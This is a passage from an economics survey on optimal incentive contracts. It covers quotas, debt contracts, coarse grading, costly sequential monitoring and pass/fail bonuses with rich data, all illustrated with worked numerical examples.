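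If payments have a maximum, two levels still suffice, provided that the data are not lumpy. Each incentive constraint has a multiplier μₖ, which is the value to the principal of one more unit of that incentive. One unit of expected payment after a given result buys an amount zₖ of each incentive, so it is worthwhile when

Σ μₖzₖ > 1.

The principal pays M if this condition holds and nothing otherwise. The cut-off now applies to a weighted index of the scores, which puts the most weight on the kinds of neglect that are most expensive to deter.

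An example with two tasks shows how such an index works. Suppose the tasks have independent scores, each uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, and skipping either task saves the agent c. Separate bonuses must be at least 8c each, so the agent could collect 16c in total. A single bonus for a positive sum of the two scores needs to be only 12c. An agent who scores 0.4 on one task and −0.3 on the other still gets it, because the sum is positive. The single bonus deters skipping one task or both, and its expected cost is 6c, compared with 8c for the two separate bonuses.

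Without a maximum, the principal may want several different bonuses, but the number of results that earn one need not exceed the number of binding constraints. Suppose three results earn bonuses and only two constraints bind. The principal can then change the three bonuses together in a way that keeps both constraints exactly satisfied. If the contract was already optimal, this change cannot affect its expected cost, so she can continue until one of the bonuses reaches zero or another constraint starts to bind. With a single incentive constraint and no other binding constraint, this leaves one paid result, as in the percentile example. A binding participation constraint counts as one more. (Models of persuasion, where one party designs the information that another sees, contain similar counts of signals.)

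Sometimes the cheapest contract needs two different bonuses. Imagine a call-centre agent who can neglect speed, which saves the agent c, or patience, which saves 0.5c. If the agent neglects neither, 30% of customers praise the speed of the service, 30% praise the agent's patience, and the rest praise neither. Neglecting either one reduces praise for it to 10%. The cheapest contract pays 5c for praise of speed and 2.5c for praise of patience, at an expected cost of 2.25c. A uniform bonus for any praise would have to be 5c, at an expected cost of 3c.

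### When pay must not fall with output

All of these contracts pay according to the score, which need not rise with output. In the earlier sales example, a risk-neutral salesperson with limited liability would get a bonus of 4c for middling sales, because they are the best evidence of work, and nothing for high sales. The expected cost would be 1.8c. A salesperson who could hide sales would then never report high sales.

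If pay must not fall as output rises, the principal can treat any contract as a sum of bonuses for reaching successive levels of output. A bonus for reaching a given level costs c divided by the average score of all results at or above it. Splitting the reward between levels doesn't lower the cost, so the cheapest contract has a single quota at the level where this average is highest. Workers reach at least middling sales 80% of the time and shirkers 50% of the time, so a quota there costs 2.67c. A quota at high sales would cost 7c, because workers would meet it 35% of the time and shirkers 30% of the time. The restriction moves the pass mark and raises the cost by almost half, but two payment levels are still enough.

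Oyer (2000), in *A Theory of Sales Quotas with Limited Liability and Rent Sharing*, uses a model of this kind to explain why firms often pay salespeople a fixed bonus for meeting a quota. Such a bonus is optimal under certain assumptions about the salesperson's utility and the distribution of sales, and Oyer obtains similar results for risk-averse agents.

The first-order approach behind that explanation can miss the agent's best choice. *An Implementation Relaxation Approach to Principal-Agent Problems* (Jiang, 2025) gives an example in which, as in Oyer's framework, sales equal effort plus luck that is never negative. Suppose luck is exponential with a mean of 1, effort a costs a²/2, and the agent could get a utility of 1 elsewhere. A bonus of 1.5 for sales of at least 1 makes the agent choose an effort of exactly 1. That effort guarantees the bonus and any more would be wasted, so the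 agent's utility has a kink there. The first-order approach looks for a point where the slope of utility is zero, so it misses this choice and wrongly rules out every quota contract. The principal would then turn to something like a commission, but the best commission, 73% of sales, earns her 0.464, while the bonus earns her 0.5.

Jiang instead starts from the fact that, under any contract, one unit of expected pay can create no more incentive than the highest likelihood ratio allows. This limit determines the best combination of effort and agent's utility that the principal could hope for, so a quota contract that achieves it must be optimal. The resulting conditions cover every case in which the first-order approach correctly finds a quota contract to be optimal, as well as cases like this one.

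### When both sides could tamper with output

A fixed bonus can also tempt the principal to destroy output and the agent to inflate it. Suppose output ranges from 0 to 60c and is uniform when the agent works, with the same scores as before. Work raises expected output from 25c to 30c. A bonus of 20c for output above 53.2c has an expected cost of 2.25c. If output is 54c, the principal keeps 34c after paying the bonus, but she could keep 53c by destroying 1c of output first. An agent whose output is 53c could borrow a little money, add it to the output, and collect the 20c.

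Innes (1990), in *Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices*, rules out such contracts by requiring that neither side's payoff fall as output rises. Each extra unit of output must then raise the agent's pay by between zero and one unit. In the example, the best contract that meets this requirement is a debt contract. The agent keeps all output above 42.8c and nothing below, like an entrepreneur who owes an investor 42.8c. Its expected cost is 2.47c, about a tenth more than the bonus. Giving the agent a flat 20% of output would cost 6c.

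The all-or-nothing rule now applies to the slope of the pay schedule instead of its level. Poblete and Spulber (2011), in *The Form of Incentive Contracts*, show this with a "critical ratio", which is the benefit of making pay steeper at some level of output divided by the cost. The benefit is stronger incentives at that level, and the cost is that the principal must also pay more at every higher level. The agent should get a 100% commission on each extra unit of output where the ratio is above a cut-off and 0% elsewhere, though total pay can still take any number of values.

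If the critical ratio rises with luck, as it always does under the monotone likelihood ratio property, the best contract is debt. If it falls, the agent should keep all output up to a cap. This can happen when effort and luck are substitutes, so that effort matters most when luck is bad. If the ratio is constant, a fixed share of output is one of many optimal contracts. Poblete and Spulber expect a rising ratio to be the most common case. *Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2021) gives conditions under which a single debt contract remains optimal even if agents have private information about their costs and prospects.

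### What risk aversion changes

If the agent is risk-neutral, the principal should attach as much of the pay as she can to the result that is the best evidence of effort. If he is risk-averse, each increase in that bonus gives him less additional utility than the one before, so at some point it becomes cheaper to also pay something for the next-best result.

Li and Yang work through the uniform example for an agent with square-root utility and limited liability, with no maximum payment. Here c is a cost in utility, so the first-best cost is c², the wage whose square root is c. Let v be the utility from pay after a given grade. The wage is then v², and raising v slightly costs 2v per unit while buying incentive in proportion to the grade's average score. Utility should therefore be proportional to the average score when that is positive, and zero otherwise. The expected wage is

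c² ÷ Σ πₙ·max(0, zₙ)²,

where πₙ is the probability of grade n when the agent works and zₙ is its average score. If the principal grades as finely as the data allow, the sum becomes 1/24 and the expected wage is 24c².

Merging results into one grade averages their scores, which makes the sum smaller and the expected wage larger. The principal can limit this increase by choosing the boundaries between grades well. Consider a result with score z on the boundary between a lower grade with average score a and an upper grade with average score b. Moving it into the upper grade adds b² − a² to the wage, up to a common factor, and adds incentive worth 2z(b − a) in the same units. The two are equal when z = (a + b)/2, so each boundary should lie halfway between the average scores of the grades on either side. The bottom grade pays nothing, so zero replaces a at the lowest boundary.

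For uniform scores, this condition determines all the boundaries. Call the lowest cut-off s. It must equal half the average score of the second grade, which requires the second grade to end at 3s. The grades above it all have the same width, 2s, so the cut-offs are s, 3s, 5s and so on. With N grades, the top one ends at (2N − 1)s, which must equal 1/2. The n-th cut-off is therefore

(2n − 1)/(4N − 2).

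The paid grades each have probability 2s and average scores of 2s, 4s, 6s and so on. Putting these into the wage formula gives an expected wage of

6(2N − 1)²c² / (N(N − 1)), which equals 24c² + 6c²/(N(N − 1)).

| Grades | Cut-offs | Workers in the bottom grade | Wages above the bottom grade | Expected wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 67% | 81c² | 27c² |
| 3 | 1/10, 3/10 | 60% | 25c², 100c² | 25c² |
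| 4 | 1/14, 3/14, 5/14 | 57% | 12.25c², 49c², 110.25c² | 24.5c² |
| Unlimited | every positive score | 50% | rising to 144c² | 24c² |

A pass/fail scheme costs only one-eighth more than the finest possible grading, and adding a third grade removes two-thirds of that difference. At least half of all workers get nothing under every scheme, because limited liability prevents the principal from paying less for terrible results than for bad ones.

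With two grades, a badly placed pass mark can cost the principal more than having only two grades does. Passing the top half of workers instead of the top third raises the expected wage from 27c² to 32c². This increase is larger than the amount the principal would save by moving from two grades to unlimited grades. Passing only the top 2%, which was nearly ideal for the risk-neutral agent, would raise the expected wage to about 208c².

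The gap is small partly because the scores are uniform. A third grade is worth much more when some results are much stronger evidence of effort than others. Suppose 1% of workers produce a result that shirkers never do, half produce a result with a score of 0.1, and the rest produce a result with a negative score. With three grades, one for each kind of result, the expected wage is 66.7c². With only two, the principal does best to reward only the rare result, and the expected wage rises to 100c².

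### How a cost per grade limits the number

Since another grade always lowers the expected wage in the uniform example, only the cost of grading can stop the principal from adding more. Going from N grades to N + 1 saves

12c² / ((N − 1)N(N + 1)).

The third grade saves 2c², the fourth 0.5c², the fifth 0.2c² and the sixth 0.1c². If each grade costs a fixed amount k, the principal should keep adding grades as long as the next one saves more than k.

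| Cost per grade k | Best number of grades |
|---|---|
| More than 2c² | 2 |
| 0.5c² to 2c² | 3 |
| 0.2c² to 0.5c² | 4 |
| 0.1c² to 0.2c² | 5 |

The saving from adding another grade is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of the number of grades, so the best number grows only with the cube root of 1/k, where k is the cost per grade. If k is 0.01c², the principal should use 11 grades. Using about ten times as many would be worthwhile only if k fell to a thousandth of that.

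Li and Yang also consider costs that depend on the amount of information in the rating. If a program sorts the data of many similar agents, the average number of steps per agent is close to the entropy of the ratings, a measure of how unpredictable they are. If it runs only a few times, the number of bits needed to label the grades is a better measure of the cost. The entropy cost is lower when the grades split workers unevenly. Passing the top third takes 0.92 bits, compared with 1 bit for passing the top half.

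They show that, for any such cost, cheaper data processing leads to more informative ratings and a lower expected wage. When the cost depends only on the number of grades, that number never falls as processing gets cheaper. They cite surveys by Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen in which manufacturers with better access to information technology graded employees more finely, some using red, amber, green and blue ratings. This pattern fits the theory, but firms with better technology may differ in other ways that lead to finer grading.

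If the principal can make deductions and the participation constraint binds, bad results matter as well. The earlier variance formula for square-root utility then applies to the grades' average scores. For uniform scores, the best grades divide the whole range of results evenly instead of lumping all the bad ones together, and the extra cost of hidden effort with N grades is 12c²/(1 − 1/N²). This is 16c² with two grades, 13.5c² with three and 12c² with unlimited grades.

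### Why grades are intervals of the score

Li and Yang's main theorem extends part of this to any risk-averse agent and any distribution of scores. In an optimal contract, each grade covers an unbroken range of scores, and a higher range earns a higher wage. The principal should reduce the data, however detailed, to a score and divide the scores into intervals.

The proof uses a small exchange of results between two grades. Suppose a better-paid grade contains some results with low scores, while a worse-paid grade contains equally likely results with higher scores. Swapping them leaves the probability of each grade, and therefore the grading cost, unchanged. But it strengthens the incentive to work, because higher scores now earn more, so the principal can reduce wages slightly. The wages also have to adjust to the new grades, but since they were optimal before the swap, small adjustments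 have almost no effect on cost.

The argument assumes that grading costs depend only on how many workers fall into each grade. This is reasonable for software that sorts existing recordings, but less so for human graders, who may find nearly identical performances much harder to tell apart than very different ones. Li and Yang acknowledge that the assumption may not suit the cost of running experiments to produce new data.

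They also consider partly random grading, where the cost depends on how much the rating reveals about the data. Grades then have no sharp cutoffs, but a higher score still makes a higher grade more likely relative to a lower one. They doubt that firms would want this, since random ratings could lead to appeals, lawsuits and resignations.

### Grading several agents or several tasks

With two agents, each result gives a pair of scores, or a point in a plane. Li and Yang show that each optimal grade covers a convex polygon in this plane. If the principal uses only two grades for the pair, a straight line separates them. The scheme is then either a team bonus, which rewards both agents together, or a tournament, which rewards one at the other's expense. Grading each agent separately takes at least four grades for the pair, since each agent can pass or fail.

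Group evaluation is therefore cheaper when categories are expensive enough, even if the agents work independently and face no common shocks. Earlier theories had explained group rewards by a connection between the agents' results. In the uniform example, separate pass/fail grades for two agents cost 54c² in expected wages, a team bonus for a total score above 1/4 costs about 114c², and a tournament costs 144c². The team bonus uses two fewer categories than individual grading, so it is cheaper overall only if each category costs more than about 30c². That is more than the expected wage of an agent with an individual pass/fail grade (27c²), so group evaluation is worthwhile in this example only if grading is very expensive.

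For one agent with two tasks, the grades are intervals of a weighted index, as in the risk-neutral case:

(λ₁ + λ₁₂)z₁ + (λ₂ + λ₁₂)z₂ − λ₁₂z₁z₂.

The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ reflect the temptation to neglect one task, and λ₁₂ the temptation to neglect both. Li and Yang apply the index to a cashier who has to scan items quickly and be warm towards customers. In their simulation with two grades, more precise scanner data shift weight in the rating from scanning speed to customer feedback on warmth, because slow scanning is easier to detect and the cashier is less tempted to neglect speed. This prediction depends on their choice of parameters, and they suggest testing it by giving some stores better scanners than others.

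## When every observation costs money

When the data were already on file, every extra grade lowered the wage bill for a risk-averse agent. If the principal has to pay for each observation, pass and fail are often enough, even for such an agent. Georgiadis and Szentes prove this for a principal who can stop collecting evidence whenever she likes. Her best stopping rule leads to only two possible results, so she has no use for more than two grades.

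### Deciding when to stop looking

Imagine a supervisor who listens to an agent's calls one after another and keeps a running total of good points. Effort pushes the total up at a steady rate, while luck moves it up and down. In continuous time, the total X follows

dX = e dt + dB,

where e is the agent's effort, t is the amount of observation so far, and B is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk that is as likely to rise as to fall. After t units of observation, X has a normal distribution with mean et and variance t. Each unit of observation costs the principal 1.

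The contract sets a rule for when to stop observing, which can depend on everything the principal has seen so far, and a wage for every possible record. The agent is risk averse and has limited liability in the form of a minimum wage. He chooses his effort once, before observation starts. The principal wants him to choose a target effort e* at the lowest total cost of wages and observation. As before, she has to commit in advance, now to the stopping rule as well as the wages.

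### One number summarises the record

The principal could base pay on the whole path of X, but all she needs is the score

s = X − e*t,

which is how far the total is ahead of what the target effort would produce on average. This is the continuous version of the score from the earlier sections. If the principal observes for a fixed time t, the logarithm of the normal density of X changes with effort at the rate X − et, which equals s at the target. What happened along the way adds nothing. Two records with the same final score are equally strong evidence against a slightly lower effort, so paying them differently would only expose the agent to risk. A lead of 2 after 5 units of observation therefore earns the same wage as a lead of 2 after 50.

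Let m be the marginal cost of effort at the target. The incentive constraint then has the same form as before:

E[s · u(w(s))] ≥ m.

This constraint rules out only small reductions in effort, a limitation that matters later.

### The cost of evidence is the variance of the score

If the agent chooses the target effort, the score moves only by luck. Its average when the principal stops is then zero under any stopping rule with a finite expected duration, just as a gambler in a fair game can't gain an advantage by using such a rule to decide when to quit.

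Conversely, every distribution of scores with mean zero and finite variance results from some stopping rule. Finding such a rule is known as the Skorokhod embedding problem, and Georgiadis and Szentes use solutions by Root and Rost. For example, suppose the principal observes until the score reaches −1 or 1. At −1 she stops, and at 1 she continues until the score reaches 0 or 3. She ends at −1 half the time, at 0 a third of the time and at 3 a sixth of the time, which averages to zero.

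The variance of the score grows by one for each unit of observation, so the expected cost of observation equals the variance of the final score. In the example, the variance is 1/2 × 1 + 1/6 × 9 = 2. Observation also takes 2 units on average, since the first stage averages 1 unit and the second, which happens half the time, averages 2.

The principal can therefore forget about stopping rules and choose a distribution of scores directly. She minimises

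E[w(s) + s²]

subject to the incentive constraint and the minimum wage. Widely spread scores provide strong evidence, but she pays for the spread.

### Two boundaries and one bonus

Under the conditions given below, the best distribution has two points, −a and b. The principal observes until the score reaches either point. She pays the minimum wage if it reaches −a, and the minimum wage plus a fixed bonus if it reaches b.

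The two boundaries determine when she stops, but there are only two levels of pay, with the bonus and without it. She never stops between the boundaries, so a pay cut-off anywhere between them would give the same wages. In terms of the running total X, the boundaries are parallel lines that rise at rate e*, so the agent has to accumulate points at that rate to stay the same distance from each boundary.

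Everything else follows from a and b. Let p be the probability that a working agent passes. The average score is zero, so pb = (1 − p)a, and therefore

p = a/(a + b).

The expected observation time is the variance, pb² + (1 − p)a² = ab. If G is the difference in the agent's utility between a pass and a fail, the incentive constraint requires pbG = m, so

G = m(a + b)/(ab).

The table compares some pairs of boundaries for an agent with logarithmic utility, a minimum wage of 1 and m = 1. The last row shows the cheapest pair.

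| Boundaries | Pass rate at the target | Pass rate if effort is 0.5 too low | Expected observation | Utility gap | Expected bonus payment | Total cost above the minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 50% | 27% | 1 | 2 | 3.19 | 4.19 |
| −1 and 3 | 25% | 3% | 3 | 1.33 | 0.70 | 3.70 |
| −3 and 1 | 75% | 36% | 3 | 1.33 | 2.10 | 5.10 |
| −0.54 and 2.87 | 16% | 2% | 1.56 | 2.19 | 1.26 | 2.82 |

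Moving the upper boundary from 1 to 3 triples the observation time, but it reduces the utility gap by a third and halves the pass rate. Moving the lower boundary from −1 to −3 instead has the same observation cost and reduces the gap by the same amount, but the agent passes three times in four, so the principal pays more in bonuses than with boundaries at −1 and 3.

With limited liability, the upper boundary should always be further from zero than the lower one, so the principal gives up quickly after bad news and demands a lot of good news before she pays. At the cheapest pair that produces a given utility gap, the bonus in money equals b² − a². In the last row, this is 8.24 − 0.29, or about 7.9. A positive bonus therefore requires b to be larger than a, so a working agent gets it less than half the time.

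### Why two points are enough

For any given distribution of scores, the optimal wage w solves 1/u′(w) = λs, as in the first section, wherever the solution exceeds the minimum wage, and equals the minimum wage otherwise. The multiplier on the incentive constraint, λ, is the price of one more unit of incentive.

Finding the best distribution is harder because each distribution has its own λ. Georgiadis and Szentes deal with this by setting up a game between the principal and a fictitious opponent called Nature. The principal chooses a distribution of scores to minimise

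E[w(s) + s² − λ(s·u(w(s)) − m)],

and Nature chooses λ to maximise the same expression. If the distribution provides too little incentive, Nature gains by raising λ, and if it provides too much, Nature gains by lowering it. In equilibrium, the incentive constraint therefore holds exactly. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, an equilibrium of this game also solves the principal's original problem.

The game helps because the principal can now treat λ as fixed. Each score has a net cost, which is the wage plus the cost of the evidence minus the value of the incentive it creates. She wants the distribution of scores with mean zero that has the lowest average net cost. If she stops at once, she pays the net cost at zero. She can instead plan to end at one of two scores, one on each side of zero, with probabilities that make the mean zero. On a graph of net cost against score, the average net cost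 of this plan is the height at zero of the straight line between the two points.

The best she can do is therefore the lowest value that such a line takes at zero. Economists call this step concavification, after the equivalent problem of maximising a payoff. A distribution with more points cannot do better, because its average cannot fall below the line that supports the curve from below.

In the logarithmic example, the equilibrium λ is about 3.12. Leaving out the constant λm, the net cost is 1 at a score of zero, 1.29 at −0.54 and −2.42 at 2.87. Observation ends at the lower boundary, −0.54, with probability 84% and at the upper boundary, 2.87, with probability 16%, so the average net cost is about 0.70. Stopping at once gives a net cost of 1, so observing is better.

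If the curve at zero were already on its lowest supporting line, the principal would prefer to stop at once. With no evidence, she would provide no incentive, and Nature could raise λ without limit, so this cannot be an equilibrium. The principal's best choice provides too little incentive when λ is low and too much when λ is high enough. Under the conditions of the theorem, exactly one value in between makes the constraint hold with equality.

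### When risk aversion is strong enough

The lowest line might touch the curve at more than two points, or the principal might always gain by moving one of the points further out. Georgiadis and Szentes exclude both possibilities with a condition on the agent's utility. If the principal paid the wage from the usual formula for every score, the agent's utility would have to rise with the score at a strictly diminishing rate, and that rate would have to approach zero. In symbols, the function

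ρ(z) = u(w), where w solves 1/u′(w) = z,

is strictly concave above the minimum wage, and its slope tends to zero.

This condition ensures that a straight line can touch the curve from below at no more than two points. For scores low enough to earn only the minimum wage, the cost of evidence, s², makes the curve bend upwards. Just above that range, the curve can bend downwards, because stronger evidence lets the principal create incentives more cheaply. At still higher scores, the extra utility from a higher score levels off, so the cost of evidence dominates and the curve bends upwards again.

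Agents with constant absolute risk aversion meet the condition. Their dislike of a given gamble, such as winning or losing 100, does not depend on their wealth. Agents with constant relative risk aversion, who react the same way to gambles over a given percentage of their wealth, meet it if their coefficient of risk aversion γ exceeds one half. Their utility from wealth w is proportional to w^(1−γ), or logarithmic if γ equals 1.

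The threshold of one half comes from how fast the money needed to provide utility grows. For γ below 1, it takes v^q in money to give the agent utility v, where q = 1/(1 − γ). Suppose b is much larger than a. The utility gap is then about m/a, and the agent passes with probability a/b. If T = ab is the expected observation time, the expected bonus payment is roughly

m^q · a^(2−q) / T.

If γ is above one half, q is greater than 2, and bringing the lower boundary too close to zero makes the bonus prohibitively expensive. If γ is below one half, q is less than 2, and the expected payment shrinks towards zero as a approaches zero. The principal can then reduce T as well.

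No optimal contract exists for such an agent, but a sequence of contracts with ever larger and rarer bonuses brings the principal's cost arbitrarily close to the first-best cost, which is just the minimum wage because the model has no participation constraint. Georgiadis and Szentes construct the sequence by putting the boundaries at −n^(−ζ) and n, with ζ greater than 1. The table uses ζ = 1.5, u(w) = w^(3/4), a minimum wage of 1 and m = 1.

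| Boundaries | Chance of the bonus | Bonus | Total cost above the minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 1 in 2 | 3.3 | 2.66 |
| −0.001 and 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.20 |
| −0.000001 and 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 100 million | 0.02 |

In the last row, the principal nearly always stops as soon as she starts. No real employer could use this contract, because the agent would have to believe in a payment that almost nobody ever gets, and any budget limit would rule it out. But it shows that the agent's limited liability is not enough to make hidden effort expensive in this model. In a well-known contract due to Mirrlees, the principal instead threatens an enormous penalty with a tiny probability, but the minimum wage rules that out here.

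Square-root utility has a coefficient of exactly one half, so neither result covers it. Since q = 2, the expected bonus payment is roughly m²/T however small a is. The total cost above the minimum wage approaches but never reaches m²/T + T, which is at least 2m. So the agent from the earlier examples would also face ever rarer bonuses, but the principal's cost would stay well above the first-best.

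For other utility functions, two or three outcomes are enough if the game has an equilibrium. The lowest line touches the curve at only one unfavourable score but may touch it at several favourable ones. Each favourable score, paired with the unfavourable one, gives a possible binary contract. If none of these contracts creates exactly the right incentive, at least one creates too much and another too little. Mixing these two gives a contract with a minimum wage and two different bonuses.

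### What changes the size of the bonus

In simulations with constant relative risk aversion, Georgiadis and Szentes find that the bonus becomes smaller and more frequent as γ rises from one half towards 1. The upper boundary moves closer to zero, and the lower one moves further away. When γ is near one half, the contract already resembles the extreme ones in the table above, with a large bonus that the agent seldom gets.

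A higher target effort calls for both a larger bonus and more observation. The two are complements in this sense, although a principal with a fixed target can substitute one for the other. In the logarithmic example, suppose the price of observation rises from 1 to 4 per unit. The best boundaries move from −0.54 and 2.87 to −0.50 and 1.80. The principal observes for 0.90 units on average instead of 1.56, and she makes up for the weaker evidence by raising the bonus from 7.9 to 11.9 and paying it 22% of the time instead of 16%. She still spends more on observation, 3.59 instead of 1.56, because the price quadruples while the amount falls by less than half.

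A higher minimum wage makes the bonus larger under both constant relative and constant absolute risk aversion, since extra money is worth less to a better-paid agent. Its effect on how often the bonus is paid depends on the kind of risk aversion. With constant relative risk aversion, a higher minimum wage also makes the agent more tolerant of gambles above it, so the bonus becomes rarer. With constant absolute risk aversion, it does not, and the bonus becomes more frequent.

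### A fixed amount of observation

The result depends heavily on whether the principal can react to what she has already seen. Suppose she must decide in advance to observe for exactly T units, as when a firm reviews the same number of calls for every employee. The final score then has a normal distribution and can take any value. The usual wage rule gives a different wage for every score above a certain level, so the contract again has a continuum of wages.

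In the logarithmic example, the best fixed sample is about 2 units, and the cheapest contract costs 3.73 above the minimum wage. This is about a third more than the 2.82 the principal pays when she can stop at any time, even though the fixed-sample contract has infinitely many wage levels and the flexible one has two. Even stopping at boundaries of −1 and 3, which are far from the best pair, costs slightly less than the fixed sample. Flexible stopping saves money because the principal stops paying for evidence once a case is clear.

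### Other costs of evidence

Georgiadis and Szentes show that their theorem still holds if evidence costs E[φ(s)], where φ is any strictly convex function whose third derivative is not negative at positive scores, such as s² or s⁴. Although s⁴ makes very strong evidence much more expensive than s² does, two outcomes are still best.

The proof works only if the cost is an average over scores, because otherwise the principal could not weigh each score separately and draw a straight line between two of them. The previous section's charge for each grade does not have this form. It favours coarse ratings more directly, by making extra grades expensive, whereas the principal here would choose two outcomes even if extra grades were free.

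### Large reductions in effort

The incentive constraint used so far deters only small reductions in effort, and the agent can still gain from a large one. With boundaries of −1 and 3, a target effort of 1 and an effort cost of e²/2, so that m = 1, an agent who does nothing saves 0.5 in effort cost. His chance of the bonus falls from 25% to 0.2%, but with a utility gap of 1.33 he loses only 0.33 in expected utility, so he does nothing. The same problem arises with the best pair of boundaries.

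If the marginal cost of effort is e⁵ instead, doing nothing saves only 0.17, and the agent prefers to work. Georgiadis and Szentes prove that their approach is valid if the marginal cost of effort rises steeply enough. In simulations with γ = 0.7, a minimum wage of 0.1 and a marginal cost of e^κ, the approach was valid for every target up to 1 when κ was at least 5. With only two effort levels, the principal has to deter only one alternative, so the theorem holds without this condition. The theorem also holds with a participation constraint, although the lower wage may then be above the minimum.

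### Observation over time

Time in the model measures only how much evidence the principal buys, so the agent chooses his effort before she starts buying. Georgiadis and Szentes have in mind an annual review that is short compared with the year's work. Waiting for evidence can be a drawback even when the evidence is free, if it arrives slowly and the agent is impatient to be paid. Georgiadis and Szentes report that Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp study this case and find that a risk-neutral agent with limited liability should be paid on one or two dates.

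If the agent has to keep working while being observed, the principal can also use dismissal as an incentive. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (2022) finds that a principal who wants persistent effort should look for bad news that arrives at random moments and dismiss the agent as soon as any arrives. Over time, she should adjust her monitoring so that bad news becomes rarer and more precise. If she does not need effort to persist, the best scheme starts with a trial period in which bad news leads to dismissal and good news leads to tenure.

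### When the first signal is free

Principals usually know something before they pay for any evidence. A listed company must publish its revenue and profit, for example, and these figures give some evidence of its managers' effort. Georgiadis and Szentes extend their model to include a free first signal. If an equilibrium exists under their conditions, the principal buys more evidence only if the score of the free signal lies between two thresholds. She then observes until the score reaches one of them.

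Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 3 and the free signal has a score of 1. The agent starts halfway between the thresholds, so he passes half the time, compared with a quarter of the time from a score of zero. If the free signal's score is below −1 or above 3, the principal makes no further observations. She pays the minimum wage in the first case and a wage that rises with the score in the second. Pay then has more than two levels, because the principal has no reason to ignore strong evidence that cost her nothing. The authors note that this pay scheme resembles a typical incentive plan for executives.

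In an earlier model, from Dye's *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies* (1986), the principal gets one signal for free and can then buy a second. As Georgiadis and Szentes summarise it, under certain conditions the principal should buy the second signal only if the first is bad enough.

The pass/fail test from the first section helps explain why. Workers pass it with probability 0.9 and shirkers with probability 0.5. Suppose the first test is free and the principal can buy an independent second one. Suppose also that the agent has square-root utility with c = 1, his participation constraint binds, and his pay is high enough to allow large deductions. The extra cost of hidden effort is then one divided by the variance of the scores.

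| Policy | Extra cost of hidden effort | Share of workers tested again | Highest price worth paying for a second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never test again | 0.56 | 0% | – |
| Test again after a fail | 0.16 | 10% | 4.02 |
| Test again after a pass | 0.44 | 90% | 0.14 |

Testing again after a fail saves far more and happens far less often. Two fails in a row are 25 times as likely from an agent who shirks as from one who works, so the principal can reserve her largest deduction for them and treat a single fail leniently.

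If the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability, the principal does better to test again after a pass instead. She pays nothing after a fail, so testing again then would save her nothing. If she tests again after a pass and pays only for two passes, her expected payment falls from 2.25c to 1.45c. When the agent works, the second test is needed nine times in ten, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than about 0.89c.

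## Pass/fail pay when data are plentiful

Two outcomes were exactly optimal for a principal who had to pay for each observation. If the data are free and the agent is risk averse, the best contract usually has many wage levels. But Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) show in *Monitoring with Rich Data* that with enough data, a pass/fail bonus costs almost as little as the best contract of any form, provided the pass mark is lenient.

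In their model, the agent chooses his effort once, from a finite list, and the principal then sees n independent signals of that choice. For example, an automated system might scan the same widget n times for faults, or n students might review a course. No signal proves what the agent did. Wages have a lower limit, but it is low enough for the participation constraint to bind.

With unlimited data, the principal would in effect observe effort and pay only the first-best cost. The excess cost is whatever she pays above that. Frick and colleagues compare contracts by how quickly the excess cost shrinks as the amount of data, n, grows.

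### How quickly the excess cost falls

For the best contract of any form, the excess cost is

exp(−K·n + o(n)),

where o(n) stands for terms that become negligible relative to n. The best binary contract has an excess cost of the same form with the same K. If the agent can only work or shirk, K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the results of shirking and the results of work:

K = Σ p₀(x) · ln(p₀(x)/p₁(x)).

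Each result has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier it is after shirking than after work. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio when the agent shirks. It is zero if effort makes no difference to the results, and it grows as the results of work and shirking become easier to tell apart.

For the test that workers pass with probability 0.9 and shirkers with probability 0.5, K is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. In the long run, each extra test therefore multiplies the excess cost by about 0.6.

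The theorem would still hold if the binary contract's excess cost were ten times that of the best contract at every n, because only the rates at which these costs shrink have to be equal. But the principal could make up a tenfold difference with about five more tests. More generally, if she gets any fixed percentage of extra data, however small, a binary contract that uses it costs less than the best contract without it once n is large enough.

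If the agent has several easier alternatives to the wanted effort, K is the smallest of their divergences. Suppose he can also work half-heartedly and pass each test with probability 0.8. The divergence for half-hearted work is only 0.044, so the principal needs more than eleven times as much data to reduce the excess cost by a given amount. Her errors about outright shirking disappear much sooner, and the remaining errors come from confusing half-hearted work with proper work.

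### Why the pass mark should be lenient

Because the participation constraint binds, the excess cost again comes only from variation in a working agent's pay. This cost is roughly proportional to the variance of the agent's utility when the variation is small, and it equals that variance with square-root utility.

Suppose workers pass with probability β and shirkers with probability α. The utility gap between a pass and a fail must be c/(β − α), so the variance is

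β(1 − β) · c²/(β − α)².

With plenty of data, β is close to 1, and the variance is close to (1 − β) · c²/(1 − α)², which is proportional to the false negative rate, 1 − β. False positives matter much less. If half of all shirkers pass rather than none, the utility gap only doubles and the variance quadruples. The principal can therefore accept many false positives to make false negatives extremely rare.

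The table shows this for 20 repetitions of the test. The agent has the square-root utility from the first section, with c = 1, and his utility from pay must average 3.

| Passes needed out of 20 | Workers who fail | Shirkers who pass | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 32% | 0.02% | 0.48 |
| 15 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 0.012 |
| 12 | 0.006% | 25% | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.00007% | 59% | 0.000004 |

The best pass mark is 10, although most shirkers would reach it. A mark of 9 would let so many shirkers pass that the utility gap would have to be almost 4, which is more than an agent with an average utility of 3 has to lose. A mark of 18, the average number of tests workers pass, wastes nearly all the data, since a single test has an excess cost of 0.56.

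As n grows, the best pass mark approaches a shirker's average result, which here is passing half the tests. With any lower mark, nearly all shirkers would eventually pass, and the bonus would give no incentive. At this limit, a worker fails only by doing as badly as a typical shirker. By Stein's lemma, a classical result in statistical testing, the probability of this falls exponentially at rate K.

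When signals can take more than two values, the principal adds up log(p₁/p₀) over all n signals and sets a pass mark for the total. If the agent can shirk in several ways, she computes a separate total for each, and the agent must pass on all of them to get the bonus.

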